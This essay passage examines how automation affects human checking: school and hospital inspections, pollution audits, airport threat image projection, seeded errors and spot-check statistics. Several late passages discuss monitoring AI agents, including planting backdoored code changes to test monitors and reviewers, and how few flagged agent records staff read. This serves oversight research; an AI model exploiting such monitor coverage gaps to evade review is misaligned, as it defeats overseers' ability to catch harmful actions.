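Companies also rely on automation to show customers that they follow good practice. A business that stores other firms' data often gets a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on its security controls. Delve, a US start-up, sells software that helps companies prepare for these audits.

In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who worked for one of Delve's clients, accused Delve of supplying fake compliance. The accusation, made in *Delve*, relied partly on audit reports leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleged that audit conclusions existed before the observation period had ended. The reports also allegedly marked controls as effective when evidence, such as reviews of who had access to a system,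 was missing.

Delve denies the allegations. It says that it does not issue compliance reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also says the material its accuser calls fake evidence consists of standard templates. The American Bazaar reported that customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network, which Delve says is made up of established firms that other compliance platforms also use.

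The allegation about timing is the more serious one, because an auditor cannot honestly conclude that a control worked throughout a period that has not ended. Similar reports could be innocent, since auditors commonly reuse wording, and a template is harmless if the client replaces its contents with facts. If the leaked documents were only drafts with provisional text, that might explain some of what the writer found. An outsider could test this by comparing the date of each auditor's conclusion with the dates of the evidence in the file.

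If the allegations are true, clients who accepted a quick certificate without asking what the auditor had examined may have been complacent, as may customers who trusted the certificate. Each would have assumed that someone further along the chain had checked. Whoever wrote the conclusions in advance would not have been complacent, since they would have known that no one had done the checks. Delve says the auditors are responsible for the checks, which may be correct, but an auditor who takes the software's evidence on trust adds little to it. To find out whether an auditor did more than that, a client could ask them to describe one control they tested and what would have made it fail.

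## Regulators that replace inspections with data

Regulators usually have too few staff to inspect everything they oversee. Many now collect data such as complaints, staff turnover or sensor readings on every organization and use it to calculate risk scores. They carry out most of their inspections at organizations with high scores and rarely or never visit those with low scores. This saves the regulator money and spares well-run organizations the disruption of a visit.

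Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, of which 100 are breaking a rule, and has enough staff for 200 inspections a year. If inspectors choose firms at random and never miss a breach, they will find about 20 offenders. If they instead visit the 200 firms with the highest risk scores, and 50 of those are offenders, they will find all 50. But the other 50 offenders are among the 800 firms that nobody visits, so the regulator cannot count them. If it keeps inspecting only high scorers, it will also have no recent results from low scorers to show whether the scores still work.

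Firms may also change their behaviour. Suppose breaking the rule saves a firm £10,000 a year and the fine is £100,000. A firm that cares only about money will obey if it thinks the chance of an inspection is above 10%. Random inspections give every firm a 20% chance, which is enough to deter such a firm. If the regulator instead targets firms with high risk scores, a firm that knows its score is low has little reason to expect a fine, unless the breach would show up in the data.

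This weaker deterrence is a separate problem from any loss of vigilance by the regulator. It was the main risk in England's schools, where inspectors were alert but could not make routine visits. However, it is hard to tell how much the schools really declined.

### The exemption for outstanding schools

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, graded them outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate until September 2024. In 2012, the government exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine inspection. According to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022), the aim was to reduce the burden of inspection and give successful schools more freedom. Ofsted could still visit an exempt school if a risk assessment raised concerns or the school changed significantly, for instance by taking on an extra age group.

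Ofsted's *Risk assessment methodology* (2019) describes how the assessment worked towards the end of the exemption. A machine-learning model combined exam results, staffing data and parents' survey answers, and learned which patterns were associated with poor inspection results in 2017/18. It estimated each school's probability of being judged less than good at its next inspection. Ofsted adjusted the estimate for complaints, high pupil turnover and, for exempt schools, the time since the last inspection. Senior inspectors reviewed the results and any warning notices at their desks, and decided whether anyone should visit.

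The model was badly suited to protecting the outstanding grade. It treated good and outstanding as one category, so a school that had slipped from outstanding to good did not count as a problem. It also had few examples to learn from of schools that had declined without anyone noticing. Ofsted inspected only 150 exempt schools in 2017/18, according to Schools Week, and it generally visited them because something already seemed wrong or had changed.

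The National Audit Office's *Ofsted's inspection of schools* (2018) reported that by August 2017, 1,620 schools had gone at least six years without an inspection, and 296 of these had gone at least ten. The office, which examines public spending for Parliament, warned that older grades were more likely to be wrong and that inspectors were seeing fewer outstanding schools to compare others with. The inspectors were losing practice at recognizing what they were supposed to judge, which resembles Bainbridge's worry about plant operators.

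The savings were modest. At the National Audit Office's average of £7,200 per inspection, visiting 3,400 exempt schools once every five years would have cost about £4.9 million a year. Ofsted was already making about 360 visits a year to exempt schools, so the exemption probably saved about half that amount, which was 5% of what Ofsted spent on inspecting state schools.

The law kept Ofsted's inspectors away, and its chief inspector, Amanda Spielman, called more than once for the exemption to end, so complacency does not describe Ofsted's part in this very well. Ministers were more confident. In the Department for Education's *NAO report on Ofsted* (2018), the schools minister, Nick Gibb, defended a system "focused on the schools that need the most improvement". Education Business' *Shortcomings of Ofsted's performance highlighted* (2018) reports that, a few months later, a parliamentary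 committee found it unacceptable for so many schools to be exempt and thought that budget cuts had led officials to focus too narrowly on the cost of inspection.

### What inspectors found when they returned

The exemption ended in November 2020, and routine inspections resumed in September 2021 after a pause for the pandemic. In the first year, 371 previously exempt schools had a full graded inspection. Only 17% kept the outstanding grade.

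| Outstanding schools inspected | Inspections | Still outstanding | Good | Below good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt schools, 2012–2020 | 2,900 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| Previously exempt schools, 2021/22 | 371 | 17% | 62% | 21% |
| All outstanding schools, 2022/23 | 579 | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| All outstanding schools, 2023/24 | 1,214 | 39% | 55% | 6% |

The figures for the last two years come from Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) and include nursery and special schools, which were never exempt. Between 2021 and 2024, 30% of the previously exempt schools kept their grade at a graded inspection.

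The schools inspected in the first year, 83% of which lost their top grade, were not typical of exempt schools, because Ofsted had started with those it had left alone longest, on average for more than 13 years. For about a fifth of all exempt schools, the last graded inspection had been a lighter form that Ofsted used between 2006 and 2009, so some grades may have been too generous from the start. The standard had also changed, and Leader (2023), a magazine for school leaders, pointed out that many of the schools had skipped two inspection frameworks. In addition, any group chosen for being at the top includes some members who were lucky on the day and will probably do worse next time, even if nothing about them has changed.

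The improvement by 2023/24 is equally hard to interpret. Whittaker, in *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*, collected explanations from people in the sector: Ofsted had moved on to schools with more recent grades, schools had got used to the framework introduced in 2019, and inspectors may have become reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a headteacher's death. Schools previously graded good are a rough comparison because they had never been exempt. The share of them falling below good at a graded inspection dropped from 39% in 2021/22 to 22% in 2023/24, so part of the improvement probably had nothing to do with which exempt schools Ofsted visited first.

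The figures also allow a rough test of the risk assessments. Before 2020, Ofsted mostly visited exempt schools when it had concerns about them, whereas the schools it visited in 2021/22 had typically been through many risk assessments without raising enough concern for an inspection. Yet about a fifth of each group were rated below good, the outcome the model was designed to predict. Ofsted cautions against comparing the two periods, and the later group faced a newer inspection framework and the after-effects of the pandemic. Even so, if the risk assessments had worked well, we would expect the schools that passed them to have done much better than those that did not.

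Exam data still had some value. FFT Education Datalab (2022) looked at 104 previously exempt secondary schools, of which 26 had stayed outstanding. The inspectors had no recent exam results, because the government had cancelled exams in 2020 and 2021. In the 2022 results, 22 of the 26 scored at least 0.5 on Progress 8, a measure of how much progress pupils make compared with others who started at a similar level. This makes it less likely that inspectors were applying an arbitrary new standard. But schools with different grades often had similar scores, so the results could not have replaced a visit.

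It is unclear whether schools declined because they expected no inspectors. The exemption weakened their accountability but did not remove it, since poor exam results or complaints could still lead to an inspection. The most useful comparison comes from the shorter, ungraded inspections of 2023/24. Inspectors doubted that the school would keep its outstanding grade in a full inspection at 38% of the previously exempt schools they visited, compared with 26% of those that had never been exempt. We would expect this gap if routine inspection keeps schools up to standard, but the second group included nursery and special schools, which may differ in other ways.

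Inspections can also help schools through the advice inspectors give. In the National Audit Office's survey, 44% of headteachers said their last inspection had led to improvements, while 28% said it had not. An exempt school loses the inspectors' advice as well as the threat of a bad grade, so even a proven decline would not show that lost accountability had caused it.

Ofsted continued to use machine learning after the exemption. It describes a model that helped decide whether a good school got a graded or an ungraded inspection. A wrong score could then lead to a lighter visit, whereas under the exemption it could leave a school without a visit for more than ten years.

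### Risk scores for hospitals

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and adult social care in England. The law requires it to target its inspections by risk, according to *Wisdom of patients*. From 2013, it scored hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals, with a tool called Intelligent Monitoring. The tool used about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and reports from whistle-blowers. A trust got no points for an indicator that showed no evidence of risk, one point for a risk and two for an elevated risk.

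risk score = total points ÷ (2 × number of indicators that apply to the trust)

A trust with five risks and two elevated risks on 100 indicators would score nine points out of a possible 200, or 4.5%. That would put it in the third of six bands, where the first is the riskiest.

At the time, the CQC had promised to inspect every trust by July 2016, regardless of its score. This allowed researchers to check whether low scores were reliable, which is impossible if a regulator inspects only high scorers. Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared the scores with the results of 103 inspections.

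The scores were almost useless for picking out poor trusts. Of the 50 inspections in the three riskiest bands, 39 (78%) ended in one of the two lowest ratings, as did 43 of the 53 (81%) in the three safest bands. Treating the riskier bands as poor and the safer ones as good was right 48% of the time, while assuming every trust was poor would have been right 80% of the time.

The tool did somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 22% of those in the riskiest band inadequate, compared with 9% of the rest, but this difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the 13 inadequate trusts were outside the riskiest band, so an inspectorate that visited only that band would have missed them.

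Griffiths and colleagues could not tell why the scores failed. The tool gave every indicator the same weight, and figures for a whole trust can hide one bad hospital. The inspectors' ratings may also have been unreliable, or may have measured something the indicators did not. Whatever the reason, targeting inspections helps little when four in five trusts are performing poorly. The researchers suggested that the CQC might do better to keep inspecting every trust or to choose trusts at random, even if visits were less frequent.

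Inspections have weaknesses too. An informant in *Accounting for failure* described hospitals giving inspectors special treatment and "sending people who are a bit smelly on leave for the day". The CQC's predecessor responded by adding unannounced visits to its regular ones. An announced inspection can make a hospital look better than it is, so some of the disagreement between scores and ratings could come from errors in the ratings.

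### Fewer visits at the Care Quality Commission

In 2021, the CQC began a programme of changes to make greater use of data. It planned to collect information about services continuously, including from patients and partner organizations, according to Community Care's *CQC ‘not fit for purpose’, says Streeting, in wake of damning report*. New software was supposed to reveal emerging risks and help staff decide where to inspect.

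The government later asked Penelope Dash, a doctor, to review the CQC. Her *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (2024) found that the number of inspections and assessments had fallen from about 15,800 in 2019–20 to 6,700 in 2023–24. The average rating was almost four years old, and about 19% of the places the CQC could inspect had never been rated. The share of inspections that were comprehensive also fell, from around 90% between 2015 and 2019 to less than half in 2023.

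Staff shortages do not explain the fall. CQC's *Levels of activity, staffing and funding* records that the workforce shrank by only about 3% between March 2020 and March 2023, while inspections fell by more than a third. The timing suggests more than one cause. The CQC paused routine inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and still carried out only about 10,300 in 2021/22 and a similar number in 2022/23. The further drop came in the year it reorganized its teams and introduced a new assessment framework and new software. One employee told Dash that gathering and uploading evidence now took so long that inspections were much less frequent.

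The CQC had wanted data to guide its inspections, but the project left its staff with less time to inspect, so trust in data does not fully explain why it visited less. The leaders who pressed on may have been complacent, but the staff were not, since many told Dash that they had warned their managers and that nobody had listened. One of the CQC's earlier scoring tools had already failed the test by Griffiths and colleagues, so the CQC had good reason to try out the tool's successor before depending on it.

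Dash concluded that the CQC had become worse at identifying poor performance, which is a loss of vigilance by the regulator. This does not show whether hospitals and care homes became less careful as visits grew rarer. Delays in reinspection also hurt providers that had improved. The wait for a new inspection after a "requires improvement" rating rose from 142 days in 2015 to 360 in 2024, and some care homes said that local authorities would not give them contracts while they waited.

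### What people do when nobody is measuring

Pollution is easier to measure than the quality of a school, so it provides better evidence on deterrence. Many air-quality monitors in the United States took readings only one day in six, on a public schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to find that pollution in these places was about 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The difference came mainly from periods of high pollution, when an area was most at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped reduce pollution on those days.

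This small effect arose because people knew in advance when nobody would be measuring. Boredom or excessive trust among the overseers cannot explain it, because the monitors worked equally well every time. An exempt school or a hospital with a low risk score may go years knowing that nobody will inspect it, although it might need much longer than a day to change its behaviour.

The reliability of a check also depends on who hires and pays the checker. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay their own auditors, who measured the factories' pollution and reported it to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a randomized trial. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but independent measurements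 showed that 59% did.

For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The trial is good evidence that more honest checking improves the conduct of those being checked. But it changed the auditors' independence, pay and accountability together, so it does not show how much the repeat measurements achieved alone.

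When people lose a form of accountability they have got used to, they can comply less than they did before it was introduced. Staats, Dai and colleagues followed 71 hospital units that tracked whether individual staff cleaned their hands when they should (*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, 2017). Compliance rose considerably after the tracking began, then gradually declined. In the units that later stopped tracking individuals, it fell below its original level.

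Staff may have come to think of hand-washing as something they did for the system. They may also have taken its removal as a sign that managers no longer cared. The units that stopped were not chosen at random, so other changes in those units may have contributed. But the result gives regulators a reason to be careful about introducing close monitoring that they may later withdraw, because conduct could end up worse than if they had never started.

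### Where automation improved oversight

Automation can help by preventing people with a reason to falsify measurements from handling them. In China, local officials used to handle their cities' air-quality readings, and bad figures could harm their careers. Cities then switched to monitors that reported automatically, on different dates. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* that reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, rose by 35% as soon as monitoring became automatic and stayed higher. The air is very unlikely to have become that much dirtier in each city on the day of the switch, so the earlier figures were almost certainly too low.

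Some officials then interfered with the monitors. In 2017, a court convicted environmental officials in Xi'an who had blocked monitors with cotton gauze, and in 2018 another court convicted 16 people of tampering with monitors in Linfen. Automation still helped, because blocking a sensor is riskier than altering a number in an office. But readings from a blocked monitor look like readings from clean air, so the government needed people to check the equipment.

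Algorithms can also help inspectors decide where to go. A study of restaurant inspections by Glaeser and colleagues, which Dell'Acqua cites, found that even a simple algorithm was considerably better at predicting which restaurants had violations. The inspections did not improve, because inspectors often overrode the recommendations. Some had other aims, such as avoiding long journeys, but their changes did not lead them to more violations. This counts against Dell'Acqua's suggestion that the inspectors contributed less as the algorithms got better, because they were relying on the algorithm too little to be called complacent.

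Inspections can also work well when people who know the firms choose which ones to visit. In another trial in Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen factories, but average pollution hardly changed. The regulator was already targeting the factories it suspected of polluting most, and it seldom punished the less extreme violations that the extra visits found. Even frequent or random inspections deter firms only if the regulator acts on the breaches they uncover.

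### Rules that wait until AI can handle compliance

Some legal scholars want future AI rules to depend on automated checking from the start. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O’Keefe and Frazier (2026) start from their own disagreement, since one generally favours stronger regulation of AI and the other a lighter touch. They expect AI systems to make many compliance tasks cheap, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, watching for security incidents and writing reports for regulators. They therefore suggest "automatability triggers", which would delay a rule until software could do most of the work of complying with it.

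Their example is an imaginary law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that took more than $10 million worth of computing to train and that made it much easier for a person without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could identify such models. The system would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and cost no more than $10,000 per test. The numbers are placeholders.

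Such a trigger would protect small firms from heavy compliance costs, and it might persuade opponents of regulation to accept a rule they would otherwise block. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that it could also come too late, if dangerous models arrive before the software that can recognize them. In Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter version of their argument, they add that nothing in their sample text would force the Secretary to make the determination, so an administration that disliked the law could delay making it.

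The 1% limit would also be very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool met it, an official would need to test the tool on about 300 models already known to be dangerous and see it catch them all, because a tool that misses 1% of dangerous models still has about a 5% chance of catching all 300. Fewer than 300 separate models would probably meet the law's definition. The official could create altered versions of a few known models, but a tool that recognized one version might recognize the rest for the same reason.

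The trigger decides when a rule begins, so it does not require anyone to inspect less. O'Keefe and Frazier's second suggestion is closer to the arrangement that Ofsted's outstanding schools had. Firms that properly used an approved tool might get fewer or less intrusive inspections. In enforcement cases, regulators might presume that these firms had complied unless someone proved otherwise. A statute might even treat use of the tool as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would rule out negligence suits.

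That last option would give a firm much less reason to look for harms the tool had missed. In the earlier illustration, it would reduce the share of an error's consequences that falls on the checker. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny the protection to firms that manipulated the tool or gave it incomplete information, and they want tools that are hard to deceive. But a regulator can enforce those conditions only if it sometimes checks what the firm left out. TD Bank's software did not flag payments it never received, and an approved tool could similarly pass a firm that gave it incomplete information.

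O'Keefe and Frazier want several approved vendors to compete to supply the tools, so that prices stay low. The trial in Gujarat suggests a problem with this if firms choose and pay their own vendors. They may prefer the tool that raises the fewest objections, much as Gujarat's factories had auditors who reported what suited the factories. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning vendors to firms and paying the vendors from a common fund, though firms would then have less power to bargain over the price.

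O'Keefe and Frazier also want regulators to automate some of their own work, though they say many government tasks should remain exclusively human. A firm's system could ask a regulator's system for guidance and get an answer almost at once. Human regulators would read what the firm disclosed only if it became relevant to a dispute, so firms would be less afraid to ask. This privacy could lead firms to raise problems they would otherwise hide, but officials who never see the questions will not learn what firms find difficult and could miss a pattern of wrong answers from their own system.

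The evidence from China supports the proposal where automation prevents firms or officials from altering the figures. Continuous checks would also close the gaps that Zou found between monitored days. The case for cutting inspections is weaker because it depends on an error rate that the regulator would have to measure among ordinary firms, including those with something to hide. The regulator could measure it by running an approved tool for a few years while still inspecting every firm, as the CQC did with its hospital scores, and comparing the results before cancelling any visits.

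## Ways of keeping checkers attentive and answerable

An employer can test its human checkers by planting errors in the work they review and counting how many they find. Because the employer knows where these *seeded errors* are, it learns of a miss at once, whereas a real miss may stay hidden for years.

### Planted guns and knives

Many airports use software called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software reveals that the item was fake, and the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The software records every hit and miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports link rewards or penalties to the scores.

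Planted images could improve checking by making screeners accountable for paying attention and not just for being at their post, since they know that someone will see how many they missed. The images could also help by giving screeners something to find fairly often. In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and real bombs are extremely rare.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images. The software had added an image to 2.9% of bags. Some images are much easier than others, so a high score might just be luck. With about 100 images per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences. The researchers advise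 a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. By the standard formula they used, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images per screener. The average screener saw 345 in six months.

The airport had also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items nearly 1,200 times. Screeners who did better on planted images were also more likely to catch these items. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), a thesis that uses the same airport's data, reports that screeners caught 79.5% of the real items on average, a lower rate than for planted images. Planted images therefore help to identify weak screeners but overstate how well screeners detect real items. It is unclear whether they also make screeners more attentive, because the study had no comparison group that worked without them.

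Scores become less useful as screeners learn the images. In the first six months, 92 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last six months it took 205, because most screeners were scoring well and their scores differed less. Buser recommends replacing some of the images regularly, for example 10% a year. The airport said it was already replacing at least that many, so it may need to replace them faster.

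Airports typically count only hits, which means that a screener could get a perfect score by raising the alarm on every bag. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend mixing seeded errors with clean cases and combining the results into one measure of how well a person tells them apart:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of clean cases wrongly flagged)

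Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases has a d′ of about 1.65. So does a reviewer who catches 79% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of clean cases. They are equally good at distinguishing errors from clean cases, but the second flags cases more readily.

Measuring a reviewer's ability to tell errors from clean cases takes many cases. With 100 errors and 100 clean cases, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. If our reviewer's true rate of flagging clean cases is 5%, a measured detection rate of 50% would be compatible with a true detection rate between about 31% and 69%. A manager who plants five errors a year will learn very little about anyone's ability, although staff may still check more carefully because they know that some errors are planted.

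The people who run such tests can become complacent as well. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, had switched off planted images at some airports for long periods because the software did not work with new X-ray machines, according to 2016 testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports reported no results, and the TSA had no process for finding out which ones had failed to report. As at Starling, nobody asked why the numbers had stopped. GAO later recorded that the TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

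The agency also had local staff try to carry prohibited items through their own airports. When it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, screeners at most of the airports did worse. Local staff may have made the tests too easy or alerted screeners to them, perhaps without meaning to. A firm that plants errors should therefore not assign the job to managers who will look bad if their staff miss the errors.

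A system can also do well at one step and very badly overall. ABC News's Good Morning America, reporting on a later round of tests, said that government teams had once smuggled weapons or explosive materials past US screeners in 95% of attempts. Those teams tested the whole checkpoint, including its equipment and procedures, so their results do not contradict the European findings about X-ray images. Finding a weakness does not guarantee that anyone fixes it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) concluded that the agency had improved its covert tests but still needed to address the vulnerabilities they revealed.

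*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests for AI companies, where automated monitors watch what AI agents do and refer a few cases to people. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. In the proposed tests, companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the people.

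Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They know of no published test of the human reviewers who investigate those monitors' flags. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers examined a different group, people approving a coding agent's requests. Pistillo and colleagues expect tests of reviewers to overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

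### Practising on failures

An employer can also let staff experience a machine's failures during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had only been told that the aid could be wrong, while others had also seen it give wrong diagnoses in training. Those who had seen it fail went on to check more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, but they still did not check all of them.

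The improvement came without any change in accountability, which supports the view that people often stop checking because the machine has always been right. The experiment was small and does not show how long the benefit lasts. Among the programmers who used a coding agent, the effect of a visible failure seemed to fade after one success, which suggests that people would need this training regularly.

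Gan and Gan describe how US nuclear regulators already require reactor operators to practise certain abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary, and to pass an annual operating test. To keep an active licence, operators must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return.

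These rules mainly protect skill, which neither trust nor accountability can replace. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. They may have become less skilled or made less effort, or their patients may have changed.

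Gan and Gan also model an organization that chooses how much practice to pay for. When its automated checker improves, the share of errors that people and checker catch together rises from 86.8% to 99.3%. But the organization then stops routine practice, and if the checker breaks down, its staff initially catch 21.5% of errors instead of 75%. These figures are simulated and depend on the model's assumptions. Even though the organization is fully accountable, in that it bears all the harm from its errors, it does not maintain a skill that it expects to need only rarely.

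In the model, accountability still affects how much skill an organization keeps. With a checker of medium quality, an organization that bears all the harm keeps enough skill to catch 50% of errors when the checker fails, while one that bears 30% of the harm keeps enough to catch only 23%. A regulator that wants people to be able to take over would therefore need to set a minimum level of unaided performance and test for it. Recommending practice is not enough. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator could not readily tell how often pilots did so.

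### Judging before the machine does

Mitchell and colleagues note that users are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. One remedy is to hide the system's decision until the user has committed to a judgment.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these three designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than they were when the recommendation and an explanation appeared straight away.

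However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an employer might face pressure to drop them. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the least help. The main comparison combined three designs, so it supports slowing people down in general more strongly than it supports having them judge first.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of forming an opinion before seeing an AI's advice, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first seemed to make them more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. This resembles Tetlock's finding that people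 who have committed to a position put their effort into defending it.

The radiologists took no longer when they judged first, but a compliance analyst who normally glances at the software's score and closes the alert would probably take much longer. A firm could instead hide the score for a random one in twenty alerts. This would keep analysts in practice, and comparing their decisions with and without the score would show how much they depended on it. Hiding scores would not help with payments that raise no alert, because no analyst sees them.

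Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention. Evidence from airports suggests that rotation need not be very frequent. EU rules limit X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time. In a four-month trial, Buser and her co-authors let professional screeners work for up to an hour at a time, and the screeners chose to work for about 35 minutes on average. They got worse at detecting planted images over time only when they were examining many bags per minute. These results are more encouraging than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention, but the screeners could stop when they liked and had planted images to find.

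### How many cases to examine again

Seeded errors reveal how well people find the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. A random spot check can also turn up errors that nobody expected. Suppose a supervisor re-examines *n* randomly chosen cases that the software or its reviewers have cleared, and that a share *p* of all cleared cases are misses. The chance that any one case is sound is 1 − *p*, so:

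chance of finding at least one miss = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of cleared cases that are misses | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 |

Finding no misses in 100 cleared cases is weak reassurance, because a supervisor would get that result more than a third of the time even if one in every hundred cleared cases were a miss. After 299 cases with no misses, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. For other low rates, the number of clean cases needed for the same confidence is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

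The calculation holds only if the supervisor recognizes every miss. If the supervisor catches only half of them, a miss rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the supervisor needs 598 checks instead of 299. A supervisor who reads the earlier reviewer's conclusion first is making a primed check, like the nurses who shared a calculated dose, and may well catch fewer than half.

Finding out whether an analyst is reviewing files takes far fewer checks than estimating how many criminals the analyst misses. If an analyst closes one file in ten without opening it, and a supervisor can tell from a file that this happened, ten random checks have a 65% chance of revealing it and 29 have a 95% chance. A firm could therefore hold each analyst accountable for the review process with a few checks a month, and pool cases from the whole department to estimate how many criminals get through.

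The sample has to include cases that raised no alert. The software at the bank described earlier raises 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 are really suspicious. If another 500 suspicious payments raise no alert, spot checks of closed alerts might find no mistakes by the analysts even though the bank is missing half of the suspicious payments.

Those 500 payments are hidden among 990,000 others, so it would take about 5,900 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Below-threshold testing, as at U.S. Bank, requires far fewer checks because it concentrates on payments that nearly raised an alert. But it can only find payments that the software scored, so some of the sample should come from the bank's own record of payments. At TD Bank, where the software did not monitor most of the transaction volume, even a small sample from that record would probably have exposed the gap.

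*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar practice for AI companies, which would examine random samples of the code and other research work that AI produces. They would record any defects, how serious they were, how long they took to discover and what human review the work had received. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed work would help show how effective review is, though staff may review the riskiest work most carefully, which would make review look less effective than it is.

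Random sampling takes too long to find very rare events. If Anthropic's staff read 50 random unflagged records a week, they would have a 95% chance of noticing a problem that affected 1% of records within six weeks. For a problem in one record per million, the same chance would require reading about three million records, which would take more than a thousand years at that pace. Seeded flaws are better suited to such cases, because the tester controls how often they appear.

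### Naming the person responsible

After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other UK financial firms since 2019. It gives each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule and the manager responsible for that area did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, regulators can penalize that manager.

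Regulators can hold a manager personally responsible for relying too much on somebody else's check. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without questioning them enough. If the executives had been responsible only as a group, each might have assumed that another had questioned the supplier.

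The evidence that the regime has changed conduct more widely is weak. In the authority's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms know what their regulator hopes to hear, and reporting better behaviour is easier than demonstrating it. A stronger study would use the regime's staggered start to compare failures at banks and at other firms between 2016 and 2019, although the two groups differ in many ways.

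Starling's case raises doubts about the regime, which already covered the bank in 2021 when its senior managers disagreed about who was responsible for the restriction on high-risk customers. A statement of responsibilities can leave out a particular promise or piece of software, and executives may not read it until something goes wrong.

The regulator must show that a manager failed to take reasonable steps, but managers who expect to be asked about those steps still have a reason to collect paperwork. A manager who asks every team for monthly assurances will have a good file to show investigators, but the teams may have written those assurances without checking anything. Tetlock and Mellers warned about this ritual. A regulator could discourage it by asking managers how they tested one particular control and what they learned.

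In July 2025 the UK government proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms. Its proposals included letting regulators cut the number of senior roles that need advance approval, and taking the certification rules, under which firms vouch each year for less senior staff, out of legislation. These changes would mostly affect appointments and annual paperwork, and the government intended to keep senior managers personally responsible. If the changes work as planned, they could reduce the defensive paperwork while senior managers still know they may be questioned.

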